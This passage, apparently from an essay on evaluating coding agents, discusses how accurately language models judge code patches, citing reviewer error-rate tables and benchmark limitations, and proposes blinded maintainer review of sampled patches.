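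Language models could apply rubrics cheaply or replace the reviewer altogether. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives reason for caution. It measured how often models accept wrong work and reject correct work:

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | 1 minus both shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
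| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

The last column is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that tosses a coin. It equals 1 − r − a, the factor by which grading errors shrink the difference between two models. As a grader, Claude Opus 5.5 would give scores of about 91% and 80% to models that are right 90% and 20% of the time.

Such a reviewer could even do harm as a second check after the tests. If 10 of 100 passing patches were wrong, Claude Opus 5.5 would, at these rates, reject about 2 of the wrong patches and 7 of the correct ones.

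Models do better with a narrower question. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges, which only had to decide whether a test demands more than the task does, were usually right about clear-cut cases. A model reviewer would probably judge a patch more accurately using a rubric of specific questions about the code than if asked for an overall verdict.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can take over human code review, citing as part of its evidence the rise of SWE-bench scores to more than 70%. Those scores are poor evidence for that claim, because maintainers rejected many patches that passed the benchmark's tests, and writing a passing patch is a different skill from noticing what is wrong with one.

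Automated tools can measure some aspects of code quality without a reviewer. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents extend a program over many rounds and tracks how verbose the code becomes and how much its structure erodes, alongside test results. Quality problems build up over the rounds. A one-off task would not reveal this, since nobody has to work with the code afterwards.

A practical addition to a benchmark that already has tests is to have maintainers review a random sample of each model's passing patches, mixed with human-written patches and with names removed. Sixty reviews per model would estimate the share of patches that maintainers accept to within about 13 percentage points. That is too imprecise to separate models with similar acceptance rates, but precise enough to detect a gap as large as the one METR found.
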